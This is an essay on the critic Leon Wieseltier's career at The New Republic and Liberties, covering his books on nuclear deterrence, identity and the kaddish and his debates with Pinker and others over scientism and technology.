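# Leon Wieseltier's career, from The New Republic to Liberties

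## Education and three decades as literary editor of The New Republic

Leon Wieseltier, born in Brooklyn in 1952, is an American critic and magazine editor. From 1983 to 2014 he ran the literary pages of The New Republic, a Washington magazine of politics and the arts founded in 1914, and since 2020 he has edited Liberties, a quarterly of long essays. In between he wrote for The Atlantic, prepared a new magazine that never appeared, and held a fellowship at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. He lost all three roles in 2017, after women who had worked with him at The New Republic accused him of sexual harassment. His books are about nuclear deterrence, identity and the Jewish mourner's prayer.

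Wieseltier figures in arguments about technology, which is unusual for a literary editor, partly because of his views and partly because of his career. He believes that technical habits of mind have spread into areas of life where they explain very little. "We have become a technologically addled society," he said in Prospect's interview *Leon Wieseltier* (2013), meaning a society that asks how a thing works and forgets to ask whether it is true or good. The New Republic was bought with a fortune made at Facebook, and a fortune from Apple later backed a the magazine he planned next, which never appeared. *The Liberal Heart* (Klion, 2023), a critical essay on Liberties, described him as "burned by the tech world twice". But the Prospect interview came eighteen months before he left The New Republic, so resentment cannot fully explain his views.

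### Teachers

Wieseltier began his schooling at the Yeshiva of Flatbush, an Orthodox Jewish school in Brooklyn. *Pop Goes the Wieseltier*, a Vanity Fair profile (Grove, 1995), reports that he became fluent in Hebrew there and avidly studied the Torah and the Talmud, the compilation of rabbinic law and argument. He kept up Jewish life at Columbia University, and in *Make Way for Tomorrow* (Wieseltier, 2026) he recalled living in 1973 in a communal residence for Jewish students that he and friends had just set up. In his last year at Columbia, he had a tutorial with the critic Lionel Trilling, who read novels for what they revealed about moral and political life. Trilling wrote him a letter of introduction to the philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, and Wieseltier went to Balliol College, Oxford, on a Columbia fellowship.

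Oxford philosophy did not suit Wieseltier, who told Prospect that it was like finding himself in the Gobi desert. The dominant school was analytic philosophy, which approaches its problems through logic and the close study of language. Three of its leading American figures, W. V. Quine, Saul Kripke and Donald Davidson, had spent the previous year there. He did find teachers in Anthony Kenny, who took him through the early work of Ludwig Wittgenstein without insisting on the deepest parts of the logic, and Peter Strawson, who taught him Kant. But he could not accept the central place that analytic philosophers gave to language. He said that whether God exists is a different question from how people use the word "God" in sentences.

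Wieseltier spent his Saturday afternoons at Berlin's house, and in 2013 he called Berlin "my other father". Berlin's best-known doctrine is value pluralism, the view that genuine human values are many, can conflict, and cannot all be reduced to one. For example, an inheritance law can respect parents' liberty by letting them leave everything they own to their children, or it can give the next generation a more equal start by taxing large estates heavily. A legislature that settles on a tax rate gives up some liberty for more equality, or the reverse. Even if it chooses wisely, the gain does not cancel the loss, because there is no common unit for measuring both. Berlin thought the loss hurts because liberty and equality are both genuine goods, not matters of taste.

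Wieseltier holds a doctrine that resembles Berlin's pluralism but makes a different and stronger claim. He told Prospect that human beings live in many realms and that the categories of one cannot explain another, so it makes no sense to give an economic answer to a cultural question. This is a claim about explanation, whereas Berlin's pluralism is about choosing among goods. Someone could agree that liberty and equality will always conflict and still expect brain science to explain, one day, why people care about either. Wieseltier's later attacks on scientism, the belief that every question has a scientific answer, therefore need an argument that Berlin's doctrine does not supply.

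From Oxford he went to Harvard to work on Jewish history, with the historian Yosef Yerushalmi as his mentor. He was a member of Harvard's Society of Fellows from 1979 to 1982. According to the Dan David Prize's laureate profile, *Leon Wieseltier*, the society was meant to counter "the excessive specialization of the academy". He never took a doctorate. "Academically, he's not a finisher," Berlin told Grove. By 1982 he had some training in religious texts, literary criticism, philosophy and history, but no professional standing in any of them. This was an awkward position for a scholar but a fairly good one for a literary editor, who has to decide which books in every field deserve a review and who should write it.

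### The back of the book

Martin Peretz, who taught at Harvard, had bought The New Republic in 1974 for $380,000. Alterman (2007) recounted in *My Marty Peretz Problem-and Ours* that the money came from Peretz's wife's share of the Singer sewing machine fortune. Peretz met Wieseltier over coffee in Harvard Square, found him "fluent and learned in almost everything one talked about", and brought him to Washington. Klion writes that Peretz hired him in 1982, and Grove also places him at the magazine from that year, while the Dan David Prize and the New Statesman date his literary editorship from 1983. Both dates could be right if he arrived in 1982 and became literary editor the next year.

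The front of the magazine carried political reporting and editorials, under an editor whom Peretz replaced often. Wieseltier ran the back of the book, as journalists call the pages on books and the arts. *Chris Hughes Is About to Turn 100*, a New York magazine article (Swanson, 2012), reported that the culture section often filled nearly half of each issue and, by design, had nothing to do with the rest. When Prospect's interviewer remarked that the magazine's ideological shifts had alienated some readers, Wieseltier replied: "Not me and the back pages. 30 years." He said that a serious magazine must not synchronise its political criticism with its cultural criticism, as a Stalinist would. Under this principle, a bad novel should be judged bad even if a political ally wrote it.

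Wieseltier had independence in his own section, but Grove reported that he also often used his influence to shape the magazine as a whole, and that a series of editors who outranked him on the masthead could do little about it because his power came from Peretz. Andrew Sullivan, Michael Kelly, Charles Lane and Peter Beinart all edited the front of the magazine and left while Wieseltier remained.

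Wieseltier gave demanding books to people who knew the subject, allowed them a great deal of room, and edited them closely. Many were academics. Klion lists the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the intellectual historian Mark Lilla among the regulars, and the critics James Wood and Dale Peck also wrote for him for a time. The New Statesman called Wieseltier the conscience of the paper, but joked that he was perhaps too fond of reviews of Kafka that ran past 10,000 words. Swanson found the pages "dense with type and argument, and deliberately off-putting". Wieseltier told Swanson that readers used to complain to him about difficult words and references, and that now he could smile and tell them to Google it.

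The section was also known for harsh reviews. Wieseltier once described his job as "policing the culture", and he complained to Prospect that "we live in a culture of worthless praise". His complaint was reasonable, since readers learn nothing from critics who admire everything, and an editor who wants praise to be informative has to print negative reviews too. His own writing set the tone. Reviewing *Chutzpah*, by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, he reversed Shylock's line from *The Merchant of Venice*: "If you bleed us, are we not pricks?" In 1988, after the novelist Gore Vidal had attacked Israel and its supporters, Wieseltier answered with a New Republic column called "Abu Vidal". That column is hard to reconcile with the rule about keeping politics and culture apart, since its target was a novelist's politics.

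A harsh review can also become a performance. Wieseltier reviewed Martin Amis's writing on Islamist terrorism for The New York Times, and the journalist Jim Sleeper, writing for the History News Network, collected the review's insults, among them "Pity the writer who wants to be Bellow but is only Mailer." Sleeper complained that the review went on like this for nearly 2,000 words, and asked readers to judge which of the two men was straining harder for virtuosity. The question is fair, because a cutting sentence does not show that a book is bad, and some of the lines Sleeper quotes judge Amis rather than his arguments.

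### Political positions

Wieseltier called himself an old-fashioned liberal. He told Prospect that he supported the welfare state, progressive taxation and gay marriage at home, and the use of American power abroad to weaken tyranny and spread democracy. Journalists usually call this combination hawkish liberalism. In the 1990s he supported humanitarian intervention, at a time when The New Republic was printing Samantha Power's dispatches from the Balkan wars. He later joined the Committee for the Liberation of Iraq, a pressure group, and argued publicly for the 2003 invasion, though he denied being a neoconservative.

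Alterman, writing from the left, thought the magazine "viciously, nastily wrong" about that war. He objected to the editors' manners as much as their judgment, arguing that they had treated opponents of the invasion as dupes while the magazine's own reporting, by John Judis and Spencer Ackerman, provided some of the best evidence for the opponents' case. Most of this criticism applies to the front half of the magazine, which Wieseltier did not edit, though he had pressed for the same war under his own name.

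The magazine's editors declared their regret over the Iraq war in November 2006. Wieseltier's own retraction, in the third issue of Liberties, was partial. According to Klion, he admitted that he had been wrong about Iraq but called the war a "partial debacle", denied that it disqualified the United States from later interventions, and judged the Obama administration's passivity over Syria to be worse. Klion objected that Wieseltier had given up the conclusion but kept the worldview that produced it. Wieseltier is partly right, since one failed war does not refute intervention in general. But, at least in Klion's account, he offers no test that would have ruled out intervention in Iraq in 2003 and still recommended it in Syria a decade later, so his admission gives little guidance about the next case.

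### Praise, and the missing books

The best evidence for the quality of the back of the book comes from people who disliked the rest of the magazine. In a long article attacking Peretz, Alterman accused him of doing lasting damage to American liberalism, but described the book section as "simultaneously erudite and zestful" and thought it was probably Peretz's greatest single achievement. The writer David Rieff told Grove that it was the best section of its kind in any journal he knew. Grove, whose profile is otherwise merciless, added that intellectuals and publishers widely shared this view.

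In 2013 the Dan David Prize, an international award, honoured Wieseltier in a category for ideas, public intellectuals and contemporary philosophers, and credited him with a learning "that no other American intellectual can muster". Prize-givers praise their laureates in such terms, so this should count for less than Alterman's grudging praise. The same text is more useful for its account of how Wieseltier let contributors write at length about serious scholarship for a large and mixed public, an opportunity few magazines offered academics.

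In 1995, when Wieseltier was 42, Grove charged that he had not become the writer his teachers expected. Wieseltier had published many short pieces and a long essay on nuclear deterrence, which took up almost a whole issue of the magazine in 1983. His large work in progress was a physiological, historical and philosophical critique of sighing, and after four years he had partly written a few chapters. Berlin claimed not to understand it. The critic Diana Trilling, Lionel Trilling's widow, asked, "Where are the books that should have been written?" Witnesses also told Grove that Wieseltier would disappear from the office for days at a time, often leaving his deputy, Ann Hulbert, to get the section out. Wieseltier answered that his accusers would have to show him when he had written nothing or written badly.

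Some readers thought the article unfair, and one wrote to Vanity Fair to call it mean-spirited. Three years later Wieseltier published *Kaddish*, a long and learned book on the mourner's prayer, which answered the accusation that he would never produce a substantial work. A critic could still argue that he might have written more if he hadn't spent decades editing, and he seems to have partly agreed. He told Prospect, "I am a writer who edits," and said he hoped people would remember him more for *Kaddish* than for The New Republic.

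### Chris Hughes and the resignations of 2014

By 2012 the magazine's circulation had fallen to around 39,000, about a third of its peak in the 1990s, and the investors who owned it were tired of covering its losses. The editor, Richard Just, asked Wieseltier whether he had heard of Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook. Wieseltier had not, but he suggested a cold call, and they soon had brunch with Hughes at a New York hotel. Hughes, who was 28, bought the magazine that March.

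Wieseltier helped bring in Hughes, the owner he would later leave. At first, Swanson found him "giddy" at the prospect that Hughes would save what Wieseltier called "a public good". Hughes had given him grounds for hope in a letter to readers, quoted in Poynter's *Morning media roundup*, by criticising media companies that chase "superficial metrics of online virality" and neglect serious reporting. But Swanson also saw trouble coming, observing that most people who dealt with Hughes seemed to think he believed whatever they did. Hughes wanted one readable magazine, with photographs, whereas Wieseltier had run something close to a second magazine of his own. Hughes also wanted readers to be entertained, and Wieseltier had been disgusted to hear David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, use that word about his own job.

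John Judis, a senior editor, later gave the staff's side in Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Republic* (2015). Hughes had told him in 2012 that he wanted only to reduce the magazine's losses and that it had to remain political, though he was already unhappy with the reviews' length and subject matter. Hughes soon replaced Just with Franklin Foer, who had edited the magazine before. Hughes hired about twenty people, rented expensive offices, dropped the editorials, and spoke of a brand that might one day run its own coffeehouses. Subscriptions barely grew. He then turned to the website and pressed the editors for "snackable content" that would raise traffic and advertising rates. In 2014 he appointed a chief executive, Guy Vidra, formerly of Yahoo, who described the magazine as a "hundred-year-old startup".

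On 4 December 2014 Foer resigned after learning from a gossip site that Hughes had already hired Gabriel Snyder to replace him. As late as July, Hughes had promised a roomful of writers that he and Foer would be "intellectual partners for decades", according to the HeraldNet column *New Republic's owner turned respected journal into a 'widget'*. Wieseltier, whose job was widely thought to be at risk, resigned the same day as Foer. Fifteen editors and writers resigned the next morning, along with thirteen contributing editors (an honorary title for former staff and occasional writers). Hughes and Vidra also planned to cut print issues from twenty a year to ten.

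Hughes defended himself in The Washington Post. Mediaite's *Chris Hughes Explains How He Plans to Un-Ruin the New Republic* quotes him as writing that he had not bought the magazine to be "the conservator of a small print magazine"; he wanted a sustainable business so that its journalism could survive. Braverman's *Meanwhile, in Washington* (2014) quotes another passage, in which he said his opponents thought of The New Republic as a "public trust", which in financial terms made it a charity. Hughes allowed that charity might suit some institutions, and named the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica as a success, but he did not think it suited The New Republic. In an interview for The Washington Post's *Chris Hughes* (2014), he insisted that the magazine would go on doing the same type of journalism, in more than one form.

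Most of the staff did not object to the magazine's expansion online. In Washingtonian's *New Republic Staffers Quit Over Magazine's Reorganization Plan* (2014), one departing staff member said that nobody on the editorial side had opposed it. Judis wrote that everyone accepted a gradual move online, except perhaps Wieseltier. He had himself warned Hughes in 2012 to take the web more seriously, when Hughes strongly preferred print. Most of Judis's colleagues left out of solidarity with Foer, but Judis objected to the profit motive. He argued that political magazines almost never make money, and that an owner who needs them to will end up changing what they publish.

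Hughes did have a real problem, however. The magazine was losing several million dollars a year and depended on its owner to cover the losses, and calling it a "public trust" did not explain who would fund it next. Robin (2014), in *The real problem with The New Republic*, did not mourn the old magazine, arguing that it had lacked energy and any real project for thirty years, almost exactly the length of Wieseltier's tenure. Hughes's plan fared no better than the old arrangement. In January 2016 he put the magazine up for sale, having spent more than $20 million on it, and told the staff in a memo, quoted in Reason's *The Chris Hughes Era of The New Republic Is Ending*, that he had "underestimated the difficulty" of turning an old institution into a digital media company.

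## What the books argue about deterrence, identity and mourning

Wieseltier's first book, *Nuclear War, Nuclear Peace*, came out in 1983, when he was new to his job. It was a paperback of little more than a hundred pages that expanded his New Republic essay on deterrence from that January. *Against Identity* (1996) also started as a magazine essay. *Kaddish* (1998) started as a journal and is more than five times as long as the first book.

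### Deterrence

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by keeping the power to retaliate so destructively that no enemy could gain by striking first. In the early 1980s, Wieseltier opposed two groups of its critics. The peace movement wanted to freeze or abolish nuclear weapons, while some American strategists wanted the United States to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

He accused the peace movement's writers of "nuclear reductionism", citing Jonathan Schell, whose *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) described what a nuclear war would destroy, and the English historian E. P. Thompson, a leading campaigner for disarmament. He wrote that both argued backward from the apocalypse, as though the bomb could explain everything because it could destroy everything. Schell responded in a published exchange with George Ball, a former American diplomat who had reviewed the book. Schell said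 that he had never made so ridiculous a suggestion and that Wieseltier was "arguing only with himself". William Evenson, a physicist who admired the book, made a milder version of the same complaint in *Two books on nuclear war*, published in BYU Studies. He thought Wieseltier sometimes made his task too easy by picking the most extreme spokesman for a view.

Wieseltier's case against the war planners is stronger. He argued that nuclear superiority does not exist, because the losses would be unbearable if even one missile got through, and more than one would. He also attacked counterforce, the policy of aiming at the enemy's military targets instead of its cities. Nuclear strikes on those targets would still kill large numbers of civilians, even though the policy sounds more humane. Wieseltier thought that counterforce let planners ignore those deaths, and that they gave too much thought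 to "prevailing" in a nuclear war and too little to ending one quickly.

He called this trend the "Sovietization of American strategy", because the planners were moving towards Soviet positions on civil defence, counterforce and prolonged nuclear war. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, mocked the phrase in an exchange with Ball (Pipes and Ball, 1984). He supposed that Wieseltier would have accused Charles de Gaulle and Basil Liddell Hart of trying to "Nazify" Allied policy when they urged the Allies in the 1930s to adapt their forces to meet Hitler's mechanised armies. Pipes was right that a strategy is not wrong just because an enemy thought of it first. Ball agreed, but denied that planning for a nuclear exchange was worth borrowing. The slogan adds nothing to Wieseltier's argument about civilian deaths, which would hold no matter who had invented counterforce.

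The historian Jeffrey Herf, writing in Partisan Review (1983), liked the slogan but raised a harder problem, which was that deterrence may fail one day and a government would then need some choice other than immediately attacking cities. Wieseltier took up the problem in *When deterrence fails* (1984), a Foreign Affairs article mainly about how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun. He recalled in *The Confidence Game*, a 2012 column, that many people who liked the book disliked the article because they thought that even considering the failure of deterrence made it more likely. Wieseltier was right to consider it, but a war can stop early only if both sides hold some weapons back and still have something to save, so he probably needed a few of the limited options that the war planners wanted.

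He also opposed a NATO pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Without the nuclear threat, Western Europe would have needed larger conventional armies to hold off the Warsaw Pact, and its governments resisted paying for them. "They prefer the nuclear peril to higher taxes," he wrote. He argued that the pledge would weaken the American commitment to Europe without getting rid of any weapons.

Wieseltier wanted minimal deterrence, an arsenal just large enough to destroy any attacker in return, with both superpowers negotiating and verifying cuts down to that level. On this view, deterrence and disarmament need each other, because the huge stockpiles that governments acquire in the name of deterrence add to the danger, and each side has to stay safe from attack while it cuts.

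In *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, Wieseltier (1985) argued against the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. He grouped Reagan with Schell as idealists who hoped to abolish the danger, whereas realists try to manage it. A perfect defence of the population was impossible, he argued, and an imperfect one would not save anybody from the present situation. It might also lead the Soviet Union to build more missiles, just as the United States had put more warheads on its missiles when the Soviets set out to build a defence around 1970.

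Some of the plan's supporters defended it as a bargaining chip for arms talks. Wieseltier answered that the United States must not trade away a shield that worked, and would have nothing to trade if it didn't. This slightly oversimplifies, because a government may make concessions to stop a rival's project when it cannot tell whether the project will succeed.

Wieseltier thought deterrence "may be supported but not celebrated". He never claimed to have proved that it works. Nobody can show that the superpowers would have gone to war without it, and he had no doubt that luck played a part. In 2012, when several commentators argued that the United States could live with a nuclear Iran because deterrence had kept the peace in the cold war, he objected that past success guaranteed nothing and that "sick minds sometimes come to power". He did not recommend bombing Iran, and wrote that neither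 he nor anyone else knew whether the threat of retaliation would deter its government.

### Identity

Wieseltier first published *Against Identity* in The New Republic's issue of 28 November 1994. Salmagundi's *On Identity*, which reprints five short extracts, dates the book to 1996. The essay is a series of aphorisms and short paragraphs with few transitions. One paragraph reads, in full, "The hardest thing in America is to be what one is softly." Readers have to assemble the argument themselves.

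Wieseltier argued that to ask for someone's identity is to ask "Who are you like?" The answer places a person in a group by one shared characteristic. But everybody shares characteristics with many groups, and the facts alone do not settle which likeness matters most, so somebody has to choose. Because a single identity is always a simplification, he preferred to speak of "my identities". He thought America's real achievement was "the multicultural individual", a person with several loyalties, and he accused the multiculturalists of wanting a varied society made up of simplified people. He also expected people with mixed loyalties to be more decent, since such a person, when hating, "may hit a bump".

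Wieseltier drew the first step of this argument from the logician's formula A = A, but the formula means only that a thing is itself, and he needs it to mean that the thing resembles other things. The error barely weakens his argument, because nobody needs logic to see that a Jewish critic from Brooklyn is like different people in different ways.

People do not choose their parents or their birthplace, and Wieseltier called every inheritance an accident. An accident of birth can explain why someone holds a belief without showing that the belief is true. "An idea may be ours and still be false," he wrote, and he applied the same rule to art and politics. He argued that anyone who prizes Duke Ellington for being black has no need to listen to the music. He also protested that "Maimonides is not like a bowl of soup," complaining that American Jews sometimes appreciated food and philosophy in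 almost the same spirit because both were Jewish.

He then argued that people who give reasons for accepting their identity face a dilemma. Reasons that come from inside the identity are weak. Those from outside it are strong, but they appeal to a principle that has more authority than identity and is open to everyone.

Wieseltier wanted study and judgment in place of identity. When he read medieval Hebrew texts as a student, the Jews in them were so unfamiliar that he had to set aside his "Jewish identity" to understand them. He concluded that Jews had been many things, so he had a duty to choose among "Jewishnesses" as well as to choose Jewishness. He thought an heir to a tradition should behave like an actor who has played a scene badly, and "go out and come in again". He still gave identity qualified praise, because it imposes discipline and works against irony. He preferred it to the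 "protean self", a fluid and adaptable personality that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had praised and that Wieseltier thought shallow.

Wieseltier recognized that people persecuted for an identity can hardly treat it as just one of the many things they share with others, since their persecutors have already decided that it is the one that counts. He wrote that asserting an identity under oppression is heroism, that the soldierliness and solidarity he disliked in good times make resistance possible, and that it is "impertinent" to address his criticism to people whose existence is threatened. The criticism applies once justice comes, when people who have prepared themselves for war have to change to live in peace.

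This is a good answer for the extreme cases, but justice rarely comes all at once. In 1994 a gay man could live openly in Washington while many American states still had laws against sodomy. Wieseltier would presumably say that this man's times were partly good and partly bad, in which case the man cannot learn from the essay whether his solidarity is heroic or narcissistic. The objection is weaker against the argument about belief, because persecuting a group does not make its ideas true.

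### A year of kaddish

Wieseltier's father, a Holocaust survivor, died in March 1996. Wieseltier had stopped living by Jewish law more than twenty years earlier, but he decided to say kaddish, the mourner's prayer. According to Jacoby's *Prodigal Son*, he went to synagogue three times a day for eleven months, usually to an Orthodox congregation in Washington, and often led the prayers. After the morning service he went to a teahouse and read about kaddish. By custom, a son stops after eleven months because the rabbis taught that the wicked suffer for twelve months after death, and he should not imply that his father was wicked.

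The Kaddish praises God, mostly in Aramaic, and never mentions death (Lappin, 1999, *What the dead bring to life*). Wieseltier wanted to know how it had become a prayer for mourners. His book *Kaddish* is a journal of that search. It alternates notes on the day's worship and his own moods with long passages of rabbinic writing that he translated and argued with.

The early explanations of the kaddish concern Gehenna, where the souls of the dead are punished. In one text, God hears prayer rising from Gehenna and unlocks its forty thousand gates, and the angels Gabriel and Michael pull the souls out like a man rescuing a friend from a pit. In eleventh-century France, Simhah ben Samuel told how Rabbi Akiva, a sage of the first and second centuries, freed a dead man's soul by teaching his son the right prayer. Jacoby explains that such a prayer need not mention the father because the son, by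 praising God in public, shows that his father deserves credit for raising him, rather than pleading for him. Publishers Weekly adds that, in the early texts Wieseltier found, mourners said kaddish only on Saturday nights, and congregations drew out the prayers so that souls released from Gehenna would not have to hurry back.

The idea that a son can rescue his dead father by saying kaddish leaves out men who have only daughters. A warm review in The New York Review of Books retells a case that Wieseltier found in a seventeenth-century source. A man dying in Amsterdam without a son asked that his daughter say kaddish for him in his house instead of the synagogue, with the usual ten men present, and this was done. The rabbinic commentator condemned the innovation, arguing that it would weaken the customs of Israel, "which are also Torah", and that soon everybody would build "his own altar".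 Wieseltier found this encouraging because the commentator objected to the breach of custom and did not call the daughter inferior.

Wieseltier's reading is careful, since customs can change, but it proves less than he hoped. Someone who counts customs as Torah will resist changing them, and later authorities did object to women because they were women. One, from nineteenth-century Galicia, forbade a married woman to say kaddish aloud in case her voice aroused a man. A 1909 text conceded that a father with a daughter "is not without recourse", and Wieseltier discovered that a 1993 reprint omitted the sentence. By taking sides within a tradition he submitted to every day, he was choosing among Jewishnesses, as he had recommended in 1994.

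Wieseltier also had to explain why he was praying, since he did not believe in an afterlife. "The only effect of death of which I can be sure is nonbeing," he wrote. Asked early on why he was saying kaddish, he answered that it was his duty to his father and to his religion, that he would despise himself if he did not, and that saying it kept guilt from distorting his thoughts about his father. He called the two duties the strong reasons and insisted he had not come for therapy. When a cousin suggested hiring someone to say the prayers, he replied with a rabbinic passage on how the kaddish lifts up the person who recites it.

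A duty of this kind does not depend on whether prayer works. People keep promises to the dead without expecting the dead to benefit. But Wieseltier had these duties only because he was this man's son and a Jew, and in *Against Identity* he had called such facts accidents. The two books are consistent if an accident of birth can give someone a reason to act without giving him a reason to believe. That seems right, since being somebody's son creates obligations but does not settle whether there is an afterlife.

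Wieseltier was uncomfortable with this position. When a friend asked how long he could say the words without meaning them, he admitted that purely mechanical prayer eventually demeans both the words and the person who says them. He also left the question of faith open, writing in a passage that JTA quotes, "I could not have lived without the possibility of religion." Early in the year he read Nahmanides, a medieval Spanish rabbi, and was repelled by his teaching that the purpose of mourning is repentance. By the end of the year he had accepted it, and he called mourning "a process of remoralization".

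### Reviews and awards

Many reviewers admired *Kaddish*. *A Sabbath Meal*, in First Things, praised Wieseltier as a returnee to Jewish tradition who, unlike most, had grown up in it and knew its sources. The reviewer took his reply to a believing friend, "I am not only a son", as a sign of hard-won faith. That probably goes too far, since Wieseltier called himself an unbeliever more than once in the book. Kirkus Reviews (1998) found the book "rambling rather than rigorous" and thought this was its charm. Tablet later called it "a modern religious classic".

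Shmidman, an Orthodox rabbi in Alabama, recommended the book as a human story but criticized its scholarship, complaining that Wieseltier had pasted together scraps of research from which no reader could form a clear picture. He also accused Wieseltier of promising to quote the King James Bible and then mistranslating Isaiah by writing that God swallows up death "in victory" instead of "forever". But "in victory" is the King James wording.

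The psychoanalyst Adam Phillips wrote the most searching criticism, in *Commanded to Mourn* for the London Review of Books. He suspected that tradition can distract a mourner from grief as easily as console him, by leading him to accept one version of it. Phillips thought that his father's death might have made Wieseltier question the tradition, but that Wieseltier had let it define his mourning. He also found the claim that "Tradition is the opposite of identity" muddled. Wieseltier reasoned that identity is an accident and an inheritance, and Phillips objected that people inherit traditions too. *Against Identity* helps clarify the distinction, because it separates what people receive at birth without effort from what they have to study before they can judge it.

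Phillips's complaint about the tone is harder to answer. He called *Kaddish* a book in which "doors keep slamming in the reader's face", and one of his examples was Wieseltier's dismissal of Nietzsche's atheism as "narcissism". Given how highly Wieseltier values argument, he should have answered Nietzsche with one.

*Kaddish* won the 1998 National Jewish Book Award, which the publisher advertises on its page for the 2000 paperback. Some biographies also list the book as a finalist for the 2000 National Book Award, almost certainly by mistake. That prize is for books published in the award year, the 2000 edition was a reprint, and the publisher does not mention the honour.

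## How technology criticism entered the work, 2012 to 2015

In his books Wieseltier had argued with strategists, multiculturalists and rabbis. In 2012 and 2013 he began criticizing Amazon, big data and scientists who wrote about the humanities. He made his case in columns, a speech and a long quarrel with the psychologist Steven Pinker, and restated much of it in a 2015 essay, "Among the Disrupted". He developed the philosophical part of the case in 2013, when he defended another writer's book.

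### The defence of Thomas Nagel

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the "materialist neo-Darwinian conception of nature is almost certainly false". He defined materialism as the view that only the physical world is irreducibly real, and he thought it could not account for consciousness, reason or moral value. He was not a religious believer, but he wrote that some defenders of intelligent design deserved less scorn than they got. Steven Pinker tweeted that the book showed "the shoddy reasoning of a once-great thinker", and *Do You Only Have a Brain?*, a review in The Nation, judged it mostly "an instrument of mischief".

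Wieseltier answered Nagel's critics in March 2013 with "Darwinist Mob Goes After Serious Philosopher," published in *The New Republic*. He compared them to inquisitors, though he admitted that nobody would burn or ban Nagel's book. Some critics had worried that the book would comfort the religious enemies of Darwinism, and he replied that this had no bearing on whether Nagel was right. He also complained that too many of the critics were scientists, because he considered the limits of science a philosophical problem.

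Wieseltier was right that Nagel's argument shouldn't be dismissed because it helps the religious enemies of Darwinism. But by the same reasoning, an objection to it shouldn't be dismissed because it comes from a biologist. Wieseltier quoted a rabbinic maxim to this effect in the same column: "Accept the truth from whoever utters it." Nagel's thesis is partly about how minds evolved, so biologists' expertise is relevant to it.

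He treated one biologist, H. Allen Orr, with more respect. Orr had conceded that it is hard to see how consciousness could come from matter, and then cited the suggestion that human minds may be too limited ever to understand it. Wieseltier called this fideism, the religious practice of keeping a belief when the arguments for it run out. This is a good point against anyone who treats the mystery as support for materialism, but the mystery doesn't support Nagel either. The philosopher Brian Leiter's blog post *Nagel's "Mind and Cosmos" Finally Has a Zealous Defender* (2013) offered no argument, and joked that Nagel's book must be doomed now that Wieseltier was defending it.

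### Scientism and the separate realms

That May, Wieseltier spoke to humanities graduates at Brandeis University. In the speech, published as *Perhaps Culture is Now the Counterculture* (Wieseltier, 2013), he set out the terms he used from then on. Instrumental thinking means asking how something works and what it achieves, not whether it is true or good. Technologism extends this technical way of thinking to all of life. He distinguished it from technology itself, telling the graduates to "use the new technologies for the old purposes". He said that practising scientists know their conclusions are provisional, whereas scientism, which offers a scientific answer to every question, "peddles certainties".

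These terms rest on his doctrine that no realm of life can be reduced to another. He gave an example in a 2014 column in The New Republic against Nate Silver, a statistician who had founded a site for data journalism and dismissed much opinion writing as "bullshit". Wieseltier wrote that there is no numerical answer to whether men should be allowed to marry men. A pollster can find out how many voters approve, and an economist can estimate how much the weddings would add to tax revenue. Even if both figures were correct, a legislator would still not know whether two men have a right to marry.

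This argument concerns what people ought to value, and better data or more capable machines would not refute it. Wieseltier often mixed it with predictions about what science and software could do. In *What Big Data Will Never Explain*, published in The New Republic, he described overhearing a young man say, "She told him that she loves me, which is an important data point." He then read up on sentiment analysis, the use of software to detect feelings in text, and found a paper that modeled grief mathematically and defined it as "dissatisfaction". He predicted that such work would fail because people have mixed feelings, deceive themselves and lie, and he asked what algorithm would capture Keats's "half in love with easeful Death".

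That prediction now looks wrong, since language models can explain the ambivalence in Keats's line. Wieseltier's better objection, in the same column, was to mistaking the consumer for the whole person. He accepted that businesses study their customers' feelings to sell them things, as long as nobody made that mistake. His objection would hold even if the software read every feeling correctly.

### The exchange with Pinker

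The New Republic published Pinker's essay on scientism on 6 August 2013 and Wieseltier's reply on 3 September, according to *The final round* (2013), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. Wieseltier had released a short video on the subject the day before Pinker's essay appeared. The video surprised Coyne, who recalled in *Pinker pushback I* (2013) that Wieseltier had edited and encouraged Coyne's own attack on the idea that science and faith are compatible.

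In *Science Is Not Your Enemy*, Pinker called scientism "more of a boo-word than a label for any coherent doctrine" and adopted the word for a position he could defend. He used it to mean a commitment to two ideals. The first is that the world is intelligible, so people can explain events by general principles and those principles by deeper ones. The second is that knowledge is hard to get, because human minds are prone to illusion and need open debate, precision and empirical tests to correct them. He did not mean that scientists are especially wise, that only physical things exist, or that science should take over the humanities.

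Pinker denied that this made him a reductionist. No sane person, he wrote, would explain the First World War in the language of physics instead of the aims and perceptions of the leaders of 1914. But a curious person can still ask why human minds are apt to be so tribal and overconfident. He also thought that data could settle some old political arguments. Historians can always find a terrorist group that got what it wanted and another that did not, whereas a large set of cases shows how such groups usually fare. (As best anyone could tell, he reported, they usually fail and nonviolent movements usually succeed.)

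He wanted the humanities to benefit in the same way. University programmes were shrinking, which he blamed partly on commercial pressure and partly on postmodernism. He thought scholars of painting could learn from research on how people see colour and shape, and biographers from geneticists' work on how much parents influence their children. He insisted that close reading would remain irreplaceable.

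In *Crimes Against Humanities*, Wieseltier rejected Pinker's definition of scientism. He wrote that Plato, Maimonides and Tolstoy also believed that the world is intelligible, that good historians and critics also practise scepticism and open debate, and that "reason is larger than science." He was right, which means that Pinker had defended something almost nobody opposes. If careful thinking about anything counts as science, the humanities at their best are already scientific and do not need rescuing.

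Wieseltier then asked his readers to imagine a chemical analysis of the cherries in a painting by Chardin. It would show how the pigments produce the colours but miss the beauty that makes people look at the painting. He thought beauty could be explained, but only through form, symbolism, emotion and philosophy. The example is persuasive partly because chemistry is so unlikely to explain beauty. Pinker had proposed the study of vision, which Wieseltier dismissed in a sentence. Nobody can know how much that study will explain about Chardin without trying it.

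In the final round, *Science vs. the Humanities, Round III*, Pinker and Wieseltier replied to each other directly. Pinker objected that Wieseltier had set aside "technical matters" as though metre had nothing to do with what a poem means. He also corrected Wieseltier's claim that only a small minority of believers have ever taken scripture literally, citing polls in which between 30 and 60 percent of Americans said they took the Bible word for word. Wieseltier conceded that most religion is folk religion, but maintained that faith is more than a set of factual claims.

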